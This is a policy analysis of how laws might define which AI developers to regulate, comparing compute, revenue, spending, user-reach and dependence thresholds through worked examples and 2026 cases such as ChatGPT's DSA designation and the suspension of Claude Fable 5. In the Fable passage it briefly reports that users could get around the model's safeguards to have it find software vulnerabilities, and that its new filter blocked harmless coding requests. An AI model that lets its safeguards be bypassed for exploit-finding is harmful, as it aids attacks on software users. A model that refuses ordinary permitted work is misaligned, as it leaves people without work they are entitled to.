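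Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) sets the compute condition at 10^25 operations, a tenth of the state laws' figure, and adds the size condition described earlier. Unlike those laws, it lets a developer meet the size condition through either its AI revenue or its AI research budget, and it adjusts the revenue figure for inflation. A developer has either all the duties or none, depending on whether it meets both conditions. A government agency would review the criteria at least once a year.

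| Definition | Compute | Size of developer | Affiliates | Year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, New York and Illinois, "large frontier developer" | over 10^26 | gross revenue over $500 million | count | preceding calendar year |
| Anthropic's framework | over 10^25 | AI revenue over $500 million, or AI research over $1 billion | not mentioned | annual, year not specified |
| Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample wording | none | advanced AI research over $1 billion | not mentioned | preceding year, or planned for the current one |

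Anthropic has a commercial interest in these rules. Its own proposal would cover it, since its expected revenue for the second quarter of 2026 was about 22 times the framework's annual threshold. But the proposal could help it against competitors. The California Legislature found that the major developers already publish safety frameworks voluntarily, so a legal duty to publish one would be less of a burden for them than for a rival that has never written one. The spending condition would also cover well-funded rivals that compete with Anthropic's paid service by giving away models. According to Baker Botts, the draft federal bill based on the framework would override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, which would leave Anthropic with fewer sets of rules to follow.

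The proposal would also exempt small competitors, which is less convenient for Anthropic. Anthropic's framework explains the figures only briefly, citing the company's current understanding of what it takes to train a dangerous model. Legislators would need more than that before adopting them. The same caution applies to industry support for the state laws. The Daily Herald reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both backed the Illinois bill, even though it introduced annual outside audits.

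Representative Pramila Jayapal's charter plan uses a company valuation threshold of $1 billion. Valuation responds sooner than revenue because it reflects what investors expect a company to earn. Valuation works badly for developers without outside investors, because nobody has priced them.

### How "and" and "or" decide a case

Suppose a laboratory trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations and publishes the weights for free. It spends $1.4 billion a year on AI research, nearly all of it from a wealthy founder, and earns $30 million a year from support contracts. The laboratory meets a compute threshold of 10^26 operations and a research spending threshold of $1 billion, but its revenue is far below a threshold of $500 million.

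Whether a law covers the laboratory depends on how the law combines these conditions. The table shows two other invented companies for comparison. One runs driverless taxis, has $300 million in revenue, and spends $1.2 billion a year on AI research but trains only small models. The other is the supermarket chain with $20 billion in sales.

| Rule | Free-model laboratory | Driverless-taxi company | Supermarket chain |
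|---|---|---|---|
| Compute and revenue | no | no | no |
| Compute and (revenue or spending) | yes | no | no |
| (Compute and revenue) or spending | yes | yes | no |
| Compute or revenue or spending | yes | yes | yes |

The first rule is structured like the state laws' large category, and the second like Anthropic's framework. Both have a compute condition and a $500 million revenue condition, but the laboratory is an ordinary frontier developer with the lighter duties under the state laws, while under Anthropic's framework it has the same duties as the largest commercial companies.

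The second and third rules differ only in their brackets, but under the third, spending alone is enough, so it covers the taxi company. That may be a mistake if the law is about general-purpose models. Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample wording also relies on spending alone, but it counts only research aimed at broadly capable models, which would probably exclude the taxi company.

Small changes to the example can alter whether the laboratory is covered, even when they have nothing to do with its model. If the founder also controls a clothing retailer with $2 billion in sales, the retailer is an affiliate, and the laboratory becomes a large frontier developer in all three states. If the founder instead cuts the research budget to $900 million, the laboratory falls outside Anthropic's framework, although just as many people may still be running the model they already downloaded.

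If a law covers only developers that meet a revenue threshold in addition to its other criteria, it in effect contains an unwritten exemption for developers that give their models away. Legislators who want this exemption, for example to encourage open research, should write it into the law and defend it, because the revenue threshold also exempts closed developers that have not yet sold much.

### Money that is not revenue

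Revenue is a reasonable measure of a developer's resources when customers pay for its work, but many developers get their money elsewhere. DeepSeek, the California group's example of a small developer with an influential model, has now raised $7.4 billion in its first funding round, at a valuation of more than $50 billion, according to Cravath's *AI Industry Developments Newsletter* (2026). That is nearly 15 times the $500 million revenue threshold, but the threshold would not count it because the money came from investors buying a share of the company, not from customers buying its products.

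Support from a parent company is easier to deal with, at least in the three states, because a parent that controls the developer has its revenue counted too. Philanthropy is harder to classify because non-profit organisations often record donations as revenue, and SB 53 does not define gross revenue. A laboratory that receives $600 million a year from a foundation might therefore count as large or small, depending on how the act is read. A loan of the same sum from the laboratory's founder would not be revenue on either reading.

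State-backed developers can avoid coverage more completely. The amended New York act defines a "person" by listing various kinds of business and then adding "any other nongovernmental organization". A laboratory run directly by a government appears not to qualify, so it could not be a frontier developer, however large its model. A company controlled by a foreign government may well qualify, but the government would not be an affiliate, so its budget would not be added to the company's revenue. SB 53 contains no such definition.

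### Making a spending threshold checkable

A spending threshold would catch most of these developers, because they have to pay for chips and researchers wherever the money comes from. But if a leading model costs a few hundred million dollars to build, a developer that spends carefully and trains one a year could stay below $1 billion.

Spending on advanced AI research is also harder to verify than total revenue, which tax authorities and auditors already examine. Standard accounts don't show this spending separately, and a private laboratory may publish no accounts at all. AI revenue, the other half of Anthropic's test, is similarly hard to verify. A search company that earns its money from advertisements beside AI-written answers on its results pages could argue that almost none of its revenue comes from AI, while a regulator could argue that much of it does.

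How the law accounts for chips can decide whether a developer is covered. Suppose a developer buys $2 billion worth of chips that will last five years, uses them 60% of the time for research, and pays its researchers $350 million a year. If the law counts the chips when the developer buys them, its research spending is $1.55 billion in the first year and $350 million in each of the next four, so it is covered only in the first year. If the law spreads the cost over the chips' lifetime, the figure is $590 million every year and the developer is never covered. The law has to specify which method applies and how developers should divide the chips' cost between research and serving customers.

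A spending threshold also needs a rule for computing power that a developer gets without paying the full price in cash. A cloud company might supply it in exchange for shares, or charge far less than the market rate. The threshold would be easy to avoid unless the developer had to count this computing power at its market price.

Ball and Ramakrishnan discuss the risk that a developer will divide its spending among several companies. They point out that courts and regulators have dealt with similar tricks, for instance through the common-control tests in banking law, and they expect evasion to be obvious when so few firms are at the frontier. A legislature could also apply the states' affiliate rule to spending rather than leave the matter to the courts. Three sister companies with research budgets of $500 million each would then count as one developer with a budget of $1.5 billion.

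Two parts of the sample wording would be difficult to check. The first covers research whose "express or foreseeable aim" is a model with broad abilities comparable to those of a typical person. A developer could describe the same project more modestly and dispute what was foreseeable. The second covers planned spending, which exists only in a company's internal documents. The law would need to let a regulator see the board-approved budget and penalize false statements about it.

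Most companies would not need to calculate their AI research spending. That spending cannot exceed a company's total spending, which auditors already check, so a regulator could first exclude every company whose total, including spending by affiliates and on new equipment, is below $1 billion. Only the remaining companies that train advanced models would have to produce a detailed breakdown.

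## Reach: counting the people who use a model

A reach threshold counts a model's users to estimate how many people a fault in it would affect, which training compute and revenue don't show. It can therefore cover a model that is cheap to train and free to use. But when anyone can download a model, its developer usually can't see its users to count them.

### Who counts as a user

The start-up from the earlier example fine-tunes a published model on court judgments and sells a drafting tool built on it. Suppose 200 law firms buy the tool, 30 lawyers at each firm use it, and they write contracts for 90,000 clients. The model's original developer has one business user, the start-up, which may have downloaded the weights without contacting the developer. The 6,000 lawyers use the model through the start-up's product. The clients never use it, but a flaw in the model could end up in their contracts.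 The model's reach is therefore one if only the developer's direct users are counted, about 6,000 if the lawyers are included, and about 96,000 if the clients are included too.

*General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's science service, the Joint Research Centre, takes the middle answer. It defines reach as the number of people who directly interact with a model, meaning that they give it an input and it responds. People who do this through another company's product count, so the lawyers are included. The clients are not, and neither is someone who reads an article without knowing that AI wrote it. If such people counted, nearly every internet user would be within reach of every major model, and the measure would no longer distinguish one model from another.

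This is a good reason to leave them out of a user count, but they still matter for systemic importance. In the example of the six hospital suppliers, the patients are most at risk from a bad update, and none of them uses the model. The study also sets aside the risks that come from where a model is used, such as healthcare or finance. A reach threshold based on this definition would probably miss the hospital suppliers, just as a compute threshold does.

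Röttger and colleagues are mainly concerned with bias. A chatbot that slants its answers on a political question may barely affect any one user, but the same slant across millions of conversations could shift public opinion, even if the model is not near the frontier. The researchers consider these risks less severe than the worst dangers of frontier models, because reach alone is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, but say they are "almost certainly materialising right now". They base this claim on how widely people already use these models, and do not measure any change in users' opinions.

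### User thresholds in three laws

The best-known user threshold comes from the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms and other intermediaries. Under Article 33, reproduced in legalblog.ie's *Large Platforms & Engines*, online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly active recipients in the EU face stricter rules once the Commission designates them. That is about a tenth of the EU's population, and the Commission must adjust the figure if the population changes by 5% or more.

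Someone who only scrolls through search results without logging in can count as an active recipient, according to Allen & Overy's *The European Commission publishes guidance on DSA*. Companies may leave out bots if they have the technical means to identify them. According to Prighter's *Recital 77*, which reproduces part of the DSA's preamble, they do not have to track people to avoid counting the same person twice. The total is therefore an estimate, even for a company that runs the service itself.

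The AI Act instead includes reach among the criteria in Annex XIII, which the Commission must consider when deciding whether to designate a model as having systemic risk. Criterion (f), which Röttger and colleagues quote, is whether the model has a high impact on the EU's internal market because of its reach. The Act presumes such an impact once the model "has been made available" to at least 10,000 registered business users based in the EU. Criterion (g) is the number of registered end-users, for which the Act sets no threshold. Reaching 10,000 business users therefore satisfies criterion (f) but does not by itself designate the model.

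The wording suits a closed model better than an open one. A company that sells access to its model can count its business accounts, although the total may include customers who signed up once and never came back. Businesses that download an open-weight model may not register with anyone. Annex XIII also does not say who must hold the registration. If a large cloud company adds an open-weight model to its catalogue, on a literal reading it has made the model available to all its registered business customers in the EU, perhaps far more than 10,000, before any of them has tried it. On a narrower reading, only accounts with the model's own provider count, and the same model has no registered business users.

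South Korea uses size to decide whether a foreign AI company must appoint a representative in the country. Its AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026. As usually summarised, the enforcement decree requires this of a company that meets any one of three thresholds: total revenue of at least 1 trillion won in the previous year, AI service revenue of at least 10 billion won in that year, or an average of at least one million daily users in South Korea over the last three months of that year. A foreign developer that gives its model away could meet the first threshold through its other businesses.

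A daily average and a monthly total measure different things. If the same million people use a service every day, both figures are one million. If 30 million people each use another service once a month, its daily average is also about one million, but its monthly total is 30 million. The second service reaches 30 times as many people but is a much smaller part of their lives.

### How ChatGPT became a very large online search engine

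On 31 August 2026, the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under the DSA, the first AI assistant to receive this status. The category had included only Google Search, with 364 million declared monthly users in the EU, and Microsoft's Bing, with 119 million, according to PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026).

The designation relied on OpenAI's own count. Search engines must publish their EU user numbers every six months, and OpenAI does this for ChatGPT search, which looks things up on the web.

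| Period ending | Average monthly EU users of ChatGPT search |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | 11.2 million |
| March 2025 | 41.3 million |
| September 2025 | 120.4 million |
| March 2026 | 159.1 million |
| September 2026 | 185.6 million |

The first two figures come from The Decoder's *ChatGPT Search reaches approximately 41 million monthly users in the EU*, the third from Euronews (2025), the fourth from Search Engine Journal and PPC Land, and the last from OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)*. When the Commission publishes such figures, it notes that it has not necessarily accepted the company's counting method.

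OpenAI passed the DSA's threshold of 45 million users with the figure it published in October 2025, but the Commission took another ten months to designate ChatGPT. *OpenAI user growth revives questions over classification under EU digital law* (Brandstätter, 2026) reports that the Commission was still assessing the service in April 2026, when OpenAI put its users at about 159 million. The difficulty was classification rather than the user count, because the threshold applies only to online platforms and search engines, and ChatGPT was not obviously either.

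The law defines a search engine as a service that lets people search, in principle, all websites. The European Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service" that qualifies because it answers users' questions and can search the web to do so. A Commission source told Agence Europe, in *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a very large online platform*, that the conclusion would have been different if ChatGPT had been part of a social network, as xAI's chatbot Grok is. The threshold might not apply to a chatbot that could not search the web and did not belong to a platform, even if it had 200 million users.

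The Commission counted only the users of ChatGPT's search function, but its decision names the whole service. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, point out that the 159 million people counted are only part of ChatGPT's EU audience, since many conversations involve no web search. They say the decision does not appear to separate search from the rest of the chatbot. Search is clearly covered, but whether the rest is covered depends partly on whether it counts as a "related system", because the DSA requires a designated company to assess the risks from its service and its related systems.

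OpenAI has until January 2027 to meet the additional duties. It must assess and reduce systemic risks, including the spread of illegal content and harm to minors, elections, public security and users' well-being. It must also commission independent annual audits, keep a public record of the advertisements it shows, and give approved outside researchers access to data. Mondaq puts the maximum fine at 6% of worldwide annual turnover.

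These duties apply to a service, not to the model behind it. If OpenAI replaces the model, ChatGPT is still designated. If a bank uses the same model for its own customer assistant, the bank's customers do not count toward ChatGPT's total, and the bank does not take on the duties. A company that built a search chatbot with 50 million EU users on an open-weight model could be designated, while the model's developer would have no duties under the DSA. Hacker and colleagues think that the DSA identifies systemic risk better than the AI Act does. The DSA is less tied to the technical frontier, but it covers a model's effects only on a large enough platform or search engine.

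Reach can also fall, which allows a designation to end. The Commission ended the designation of Stripchat, an adult video platform, in May 2025, and the additional duties lapsed four months later. A model's training compute never falls, so under a compute threshold, a model that people have stopped using stays covered unless the law provides another way to remove it.

### Why an open-weight developer cannot count its users

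When someone uses a closed model, the request goes to servers run by the developer or a contracted partner, so the developer can record the request or require the partner to report it. An open-weight model runs on the computers of whoever has a copy, and the developer normally receives no information about how it is used. The developer could require registration before download, but this would identify only the people who downloaded the model from the official page. Those people may then run it for thousands of others, or pass on the weights where the licence allows it.

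The developer can usually see the number of downloads. Most developers publish their weights on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, which displays a download count for each one. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) explains that a download is any request for the model's files, including one made by a computer program. Software that fetches the model each time it runs therefore adds to the total, even if no person reads the output. The count can also understate use, because a company can download the weights once, store them on its own servers and never need Hugging Face again.

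Suppose 40 software companies use a small model, A, to check that their products work. Each company runs 100 automated tests a day, and every test downloads the model again. In a 30-day month, this produces 40 × 100 × 30 = 120,000 downloads, although only 400 engineers see the results. A host downloads model B once and uses it to run a chatbot for a million people.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
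| Downloads in the month | 120,000 | 1 |
| Downloads, at most one per company per day | 1,200 | 1 |
| People who use the model | 400 | 1,000,000 |

Model A has 120,000 times as many downloads as model B, but model B has 2,500 times as many users. Filtering the data fixes only part of the problem. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) counts no more than one download per user per day, which would reduce model A's total to 1,200 if each company counted as one user. But filtering can't show that a million people use model B through a single download. The same study drops models with fewer than 200 downloads in total, so it would leave out model B if nobody else had downloaded it.

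### What downloads and derivatives can show

Lambert and Brand track about 1,500 open language models. By March 2026, they had recorded 2.04 billion downloads of these models, six times as many as a year earlier. Alibaba's Qwen models accounted for 942.1 million and Meta's Llama models for 476 million. About three quarters of the downloads were of models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. In February 2026, six small Qwen3 models had 32.9 million downloads, roughly as many as all the tracked models from six other developers, including OpenAI and Mistral. Some of these downloads surely reflect real popularity, since small models run on cheap hardware, but Lambert and Brand say automated downloads inflate the figures for small models in particular.

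They nevertheless find that other available usage data correlate strongly with downloads and show the same trends. Their figures support this well for countries: Chinese models lead in downloads, in new derivative models, and in traffic through OpenRouter, a service that passes software developers' requests to many different models. The measures agree less well on individual developers, which is where a law would need them to agree. Meta's share of open-model traffic on OpenRouter fell from 37.4% in January 2025 to zero a year later, even though Llama is still among the most downloaded families. The data include only the ten busiest open models each month, so Meta may still have had some traffic. But a regulator that looked at downloads would probably pick out Meta, while one that looked at OpenRouter would start with DeepSeek and Xiaomi, which had 31.1% and 27.2% of the traffic.

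The result also depends on which models the researchers include. Lambert and Brand's totals imply that Chinese models received about 62% of downloads between March 2025 and March 2026, and American models about 32%. Hugging Face's own report for almost the same year, as cited in the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, gives 41% for Chinese models and 36.5% for American models. Both use data from the same website, so the figures probably differ because Lambert and Brand count only a selected list of language models, not other kinds such as image generators.

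Robustness checks do not solve this problem. *Learning From the Best* (2026), a study of what popular models on Hugging Face have in common, repeated its analysis without the models with extremely high download counts, and its main results hardly changed. That makes the study's findings more credible, but it does not help a regulator determine whether a particular model has five million users or 50 million.

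Derivative models are a better guide to how far a flaw might spread, because a model fine-tuned from a faulty one may inherit the fault. Qwen accounted for 69% of the new derivatives that Lambert and Brand counted in February 2026, and Llama for 11%. The Manhattan Institute puts the total number of Qwen derivatives on Hugging Face at 151,448. But a student's experiment that nobody else has opened counts the same as a model behind a national health service's chatbot. Lambert and Brand include only derivatives with more than five downloads, but some spam still got through.

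*Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) provides another indirect measure by looking at which models scientists name in their papers. Among papers that used a single family of models, 22% used Qwen, 1.9% used Google's Gemma and 0.7% used OpenAI's open-weight models. Unlike download counts, these figures show that a person chose the model and used it. But researchers have unusual needs, such as repeating an experiment on exactly the same weights, so their choices are weak evidence of what the public uses.

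### Traffic through hosts, and the 80% figure

*The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) gives the most widely quoted estimate of how much people use open models. It reports that, in OpenRouter's records, closed models handled about 80% of the tokens and received about 96% of the revenue. The records cover May to September 2025, according to MIT Sloan.

Closed models' share of revenue mostly reflects their share of tokens and their higher price. They cost about six times as much per token, so for every 100 tokens, customers paid for 80 closed-model tokens at a price of 6 and 20 open-model tokens at a price of 1. Closed models therefore received 480 of the 500 spent, or 96%. The revenue share gives no further information about the number of users.

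OpenRouter handles just under 1% of the market for running language models. Nagle told MIT Sloan that it attracts customers who are more willing than most to use open models, since its purpose is to make switching easy. The study also leaves out subscription chatbots such as ChatGPT, which are mostly closed. Both facts suggest that the true share of closed models was higher than 80%. But the study excludes fine-tuned models and models that people run on their own computers, which make up much of the use of open models. Nobody knows how large this missing use is, so there is no simple way to correct the 80% figure.

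The figure is also out of date, at least for OpenRouter. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens of the service's traffic, found that open-weight models had reached about a third of usage by late 2025. In a snapshot from June 2026, the investor Tunguz put them at 69.1% of the traffic he could classify as open or closed. His blog is weaker evidence than the two studies, and the three sources may classify models differently, but a rise from about 20% to 69% is probably too large for differences in classification alone to explain.

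*The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) cites an estimate that open-weight models handle about 48% of OpenRouter's tokens and reports that they earn only about 15% of the revenue. If closed models still cost six times as much per token, even a 69% share of tokens would bring open models only about 27% of the revenue. A revenue threshold would therefore still understate how much people use open models, even if they handled most of the traffic.

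Token counts are also a poor measure of how many people use a model. A software agent that works on a large program all day might process 60 million tokens, while a student who asks a chatbot a few questions might use 3,000, so the agent would add as much to the traffic figures as 20,000 students. Hosted traffic can show that a model is heavily used, but a law concerned with the number of people affected would still need a count of users.

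### Asking the hosts to count

Röttger and colleagues reject all the public measures, including downloads, because none shows how many people in the EU use a specific model in a given month. They also reject surveys of the public. Most people know that they use ChatGPT but not which model version answers them, and a regulator would have to repeat the survey often with a large sample in every member state. People who use an open-weight model through a bank's app or a hospital website may not know that they are using one at all.

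The study instead proposes collecting the numbers from the organisation that makes a model available to users, either through an app or through an application programming interface (API), which lets other software send requests to the model. It calls this organisation the "model provider". Unlike a provider under the AI Act, a model provider can be a host that runs somebody else's open-weight model, in which case the host would report the numbers instead of the developer.

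Each month, a host would report three numbers for every general-purpose model it runs:

- the registered users who sent the model more than a set number of requests through an app or website;
- the unique internet addresses that did so without registering;
- the API users who did so.

Röttger and colleagues suggest setting the minimum number of requests above one, so that someone who tries a model once does not count. A regulator would then add up the reports for each model. These totals would correct the download counts in the earlier example, because model B's host would report a million users and model A's 400 engineers would be too few to matter.

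The number of API users is a weak measure on its own, because one API user may be a company with millions of customers. Under the study's approach, that company would report the users of its own app. This adds the company itself to the count as an API user, but one extra user makes no practical difference.

Röttger and colleagues expect the overall effect of double counting to be negligible. That is plausible for a model that most people reach through one popular chatbot, but less so for one that companies have built into many unrelated products. If a shopping app, a bank and a language course each have two million users and all run the same open-weight model, adding up their users would give six million, although they might be the same two million people.

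The proposal has two thresholds. The first determines which hosts must report, and would probably be in the thousands of users, which would cover hundreds of organisations. The second determines when a model's total reach becomes relevant to systemic risk, and would probably be in the millions. The study gives no exact figures because so little is known about how many people use each model. It suggests collecting reports for several months before setting the thresholds.

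The reporting threshold leads to undercounting, especially of people who use open-weight models. Suppose 5,000 companies each run the same model on their own servers for 400 employees. The model has two million users, but no company has enough of them to report, so the official total is zero. If the model were closed, its developer would serve all two million users and report them. Lowering the threshold to 400 would include these users in the count, but thousands of ordinary companies would then have to file monthly reports on software they use internally.

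The study leaves out people who run a model on their own computers for personal use, on the assumption that they are too few to affect the total. That assumption may become harder to defend as small models improve. An app can include the weights in its installation file and run the model entirely on the user's phone, in which case the app's maker knows how many people installed it but may never see their requests to the model.

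The study counts users of a specific model but gives no rule for adding people who use modified versions of it. If ten companies fine-tune one open-weight model and each serves 800,000 people, a regulator could record ten models with 800,000 users each or one with eight million. The separate totals are right for a bias that one company introduced during fine-tuning, but the combined total is better for a flaw in the original weights. To calculate the combined total, the regulator needs each host to disclose which model its version came from.

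Röttger and colleagues do not address whether the AI Act already allows the Commission to demand these reports. The Act's list of operators has no separate entry for hosts, so a general duty for them to report would probably need new legislation. The reports would also go to the regulator, so the open-weight developer might still not know its own total. A fair law would have to ensure that the developer learned when its model was approaching the threshold.

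## Dependence: what happens when a model is withdrawn or defective

Users depend more on a model when losing it would be more serious and replacing it would take longer. A user count does not measure this, because it treats someone who would hardly notice losing the model the same as someone who could not work without it.

A model with few users can create far more dependence than one with millions if it is harder to replace and its loss would do more harm. Suppose a travel app uses a model to translate menus for 30 million people. If that model disappeared, the app's maker could switch to one of a dozen others in an afternoon, and in the meantime some travellers would order the wrong dish. Suppose also that twelve blood banks use a different model to match rare blood types, and that a medical regulator took 18 months to approve it and has approved no other. Perhaps 200 people use this model,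 but its disappearance could endanger patients for more than a year.

Replacing a model usually takes longer than finding a rival one. Users have to adapt their instructions and software to the new model, test the results, and sometimes get approval. The new provider also needs enough chips to serve them. One company can move to another provider in an hour, but that provider may be unable to serve a million new customers at once. The time one customer needs therefore understates how long it would take all of them to switch together.

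### One hundred organisations, two failures

Dependence also varies with whether a model is withdrawn or keeps running with a defect. A hypothetical example shows how differently the two cases affect hosted and open-weight models.

Suppose 100 organisations use a model that runs only on its developer's servers, and the developer shuts it down without warning. Seventy organisations take one day to switch to a rival. Twenty need 30 days to rewrite and test their software, and ten need 180 days because a regulator must approve the replacement. Together they lose 70 × 1 + 20 × 30 + 10 × 180 = 2,470 organisation-days of service, nearly three quarters of them at the ten organisations that need regulatory approval.

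Now suppose the model is open-weight, and 60 organisations run their own copies, 30 use independent hosts, and 10 use the developer's own service. If the developer shuts down, only those 10 lose access, and they can probably find another host for the same model within two days, so the loss is 20 organisation-days.

A defect reverses the result. Suppose both models misread certain dates, and nobody notices for ten days. The developer of the hosted model then corrects it for everyone, after 100 × 10 = 1,000 organisation-days of faulty service. The open-weight developer publishes a correction on the same day, and its own ten customers get it immediately. The independent hosts, which serve 30 organisations, take five more days to install it. Of the organisations with their own copies, 40 take 30 more days and 20 never hear about the problem. Over the first year, the open-weight model's faulty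 service totals 10 × 10 + 30 × 15 + 40 × 40 + 20 × 365 = 9,450 organisation-days.

| | Hosted model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations that lose the model in a withdrawal | 100 | 10 |
| Organisation-days without the model | 2,470 | 20 |
| Organisations exposed to the defect at first | 100 | 100 |
| Organisation-days with the defect, first year | 1,000 | 9,450 |

The 20 organisations that never update account for most of the last figure. If they installed the correction as quickly as the other 40, the total would fall to 2,950, still almost three times the hosted figure. But an organisation that has the weights can sometimes fix a flaw without waiting for the developer.

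Central updates can also spread a defect. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. An organisation that is slow to install new weights delays its exposure to new flaws, though it also keeps old ones for longer.

### Claude Fable 5: a withdrawal without notice

In June 2026, a US government order led Anthropic to withdraw two leading hosted models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which it had released on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos had fewer and went only to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity. On the evening of 12 June, the government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including those in the United States, from using either model. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying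 Fable 5* (2026), the company could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the order on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day, after about 18 days offline. Customers who used it through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft waited longer.

The law firm Greenberg Traurig observed that the order's effect on business was broader than its target. A government that objects to only some users of a hosted model can therefore end access for all of them.

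The loss of Fable 5 was smaller than one would expect from its number of users. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the model as "deployed to hundreds of millions of people", but it had been out for only three days, so hardly anyone could have reorganised their work around it. Anthropic's other models kept running. The Next Web reported that developers who had been evaluating Fable for their products went back to GPT-5.5 or Anthropic's earlier Opus models, which was a significant downgrade for coding-heavy work.

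Some customers did not have to switch models themselves. *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back*, a notice from the software company Cosmic to its customers, explained that any automated work rerouted to Opus 4.8 during the suspension would stay there until someone switched it back. The consultancy Gartner advised companies not to rely on this kind of automatic fallback, but to choose a replacement for each task and pause work that could not tolerate lower quality. Companies still depend on the original model for that work, even if another model is available within minutes.

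Fable is thus closer to the translation app than to the blood banks. The episode provides little evidence of what would happen if a government suspended a model that hospitals had used for three years, or all of a company's models at once.

Mythos is a better example of dependence. Anthropic claims that Mythos finds and exploits software vulnerabilities more effectively than any other model. If so, its few users lost something no rival could supply. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reported that the government let more than 100 US companies and federal agencies use Mythos again in the week before Fable returned.

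Fable came back with a new safety filter. Anthropic acknowledged that the filter flagged harmless coding requests more often, and said the service would pass any blocked request to Opus 4.8. IBTimes UK's *'Do Not Small Talk Me, I'm Expensive, I'm Paranoid'* relayed a claim by a testing group, BridgeMind, that the model's debugging score had fallen from 86.2 to 25.9. Nobody had independently verified the claim, but even a smaller drop would matter to a customer who had tested the old version. A developer can change a hosted model without renaming it, whereas a downloaded copy stays the same until its user replaces it.

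A developer's ability to switch off a hosted model makes its users vulnerable to withdrawal, but it also makes it possible to stop a dangerous model. The government issued the order because it was worried about a report that users could get around Fable's safeguards and have it identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, including Kimi K2.7, part of a Chinese family of open models. The government could make Anthropic switch off Fable within hours, but it had no comparable way to switch off copies of an open model on other people's computers.

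### Cursor and withdrawals with notice

Companies also stop supplying models to one another. Cursor is a programming tool that offers models from several developers. SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, completed its purchase of Cursor on 14 August 2026. Two weeks later, OpenAI announced in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it intended to stop supplying Cursor on 12 November, 76 days after the notice. It also refused to supply Cursor with future models in the meantime. OpenAI said it could not be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms of service, and pointed to contracts that Elon Musk's companies had broken.

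OpenAI never carried out the cutoff. *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI extended the deadline when it arrived and reached a new agreement with SpaceX on 2 December, after SpaceX had changed Cursor's name to Grok Build. Existing models stayed available throughout, so Cursor's customers lost at most some months of access to newer ones.

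The planned cutoff would probably have had mild effects too. Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, wrote that OpenAI's models served "about 5% of Cursor user traffic" (IBTimes Australia, *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models*). Truell had reason to make the dispute look minor to customers, but he was also in the best position to know the figure. Anthropic promised to keep increasing the computing power behind its own models in Cursor (Engadget, *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition*). Customers who still wanted OpenAI's models could have bought access from OpenAI directly and connected it to Cursor. Some of Cursor's most convenient features would not have worked with this access, because they require models that Cursor supplies (Popular AI, *OpenAI is cutting Cursor off*, 2026).

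Cursor could have coped with losing OpenAI because it had already spread its traffic across suppliers. A similar tool that relied on OpenAI for 95% of its traffic would have had the same 76 days to replace nearly all of it. Dependence therefore varies with the user as well as the model, so a regulator cannot infer it from a developer's sales figures.

AI Central's *Access Revoked* describes two earlier disputes of this kind. Anthropic restricted the coding tool Windsurf's access to Claude in June 2025, amid reports that OpenAI might buy Windsurf, and cut off OpenAI's own access two months later. In both cases, Anthropic was competing with its customer or its customer's likely owner. An open-weight developer may have the same motive to cut off a rival, and it can sue one that breaks its licence, but it cannot turn off the rival's copy of the model.

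Most withdrawals are routine. In June 2026, OpenAI gave customers six months' notice that it would remove GPT-5, o3 and several related models from its programming interface on 11 December. TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026) warned that OpenAI would not reroute requests automatically, so programs still using these models would receive errors. Fine-tuned versions stop working on the same day. If the start-up from the earlier example had fine-tuned its contract tool from one of these models instead of from published weights, it would have had to rebuild the tool on another model within six months.

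The replacement can also cost more. OpenAI recommended GPT-6.1 Terra to users of GPT-5 mini, but by TecAdmin's comparison, it cost $1 instead of $0.25 per million input tokens and $5 instead of $2 per million output tokens. Other users miss qualities that are hard to price. When OpenAI announced that GPT-5.6 would leave ChatGPT on 23 December, TechRadar's *ChatGPT-5.6 fans mourn model’s demise as OpenAI confirms retirement date* quoted a user who considered it the only usable model for cybersecurity research. A few complaints on social media cannot show how common such losses are, but they do show why a newer model with better average scores may not be a full replacement.

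### European firms and Chinese open models

The German search engine Ecosia does not depend heavily on any one model supplier, since it changed suppliers twice in about five months in 2026. It replaced OpenAI's models with those of the French company Mistral in May, and by October had replaced Mistral's with open models, including the Chinese families Qwen, GLM and Kimi. Observator News' *UE testează modele chinezești de inteligență artificială* reports Ecosia's claim that the second change roughly halved its costs and improved quality. Ecosia's chief executive also complained about Mistral's servers and reliance on foreign investors.

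Other companies use several models. Siemens combines Chinese, American and French suppliers to reduce its dependence on each, according to Realtid's *Företag i väst väljer kinesisk AI*. The delivery company DoorDash uses Kimi K2.6 for simpler tasks and American models for harder ones. Lindy, a start-up in San Francisco, moved entirely to DeepSeek. According to Realtid, companies make such moves mainly for cost and independence from American suppliers, and the American export restrictions made them worry about relying on a single supplier or country. Ecosia left OpenAI before Washington suspended Fable, so the suspension cannot explain its departure.

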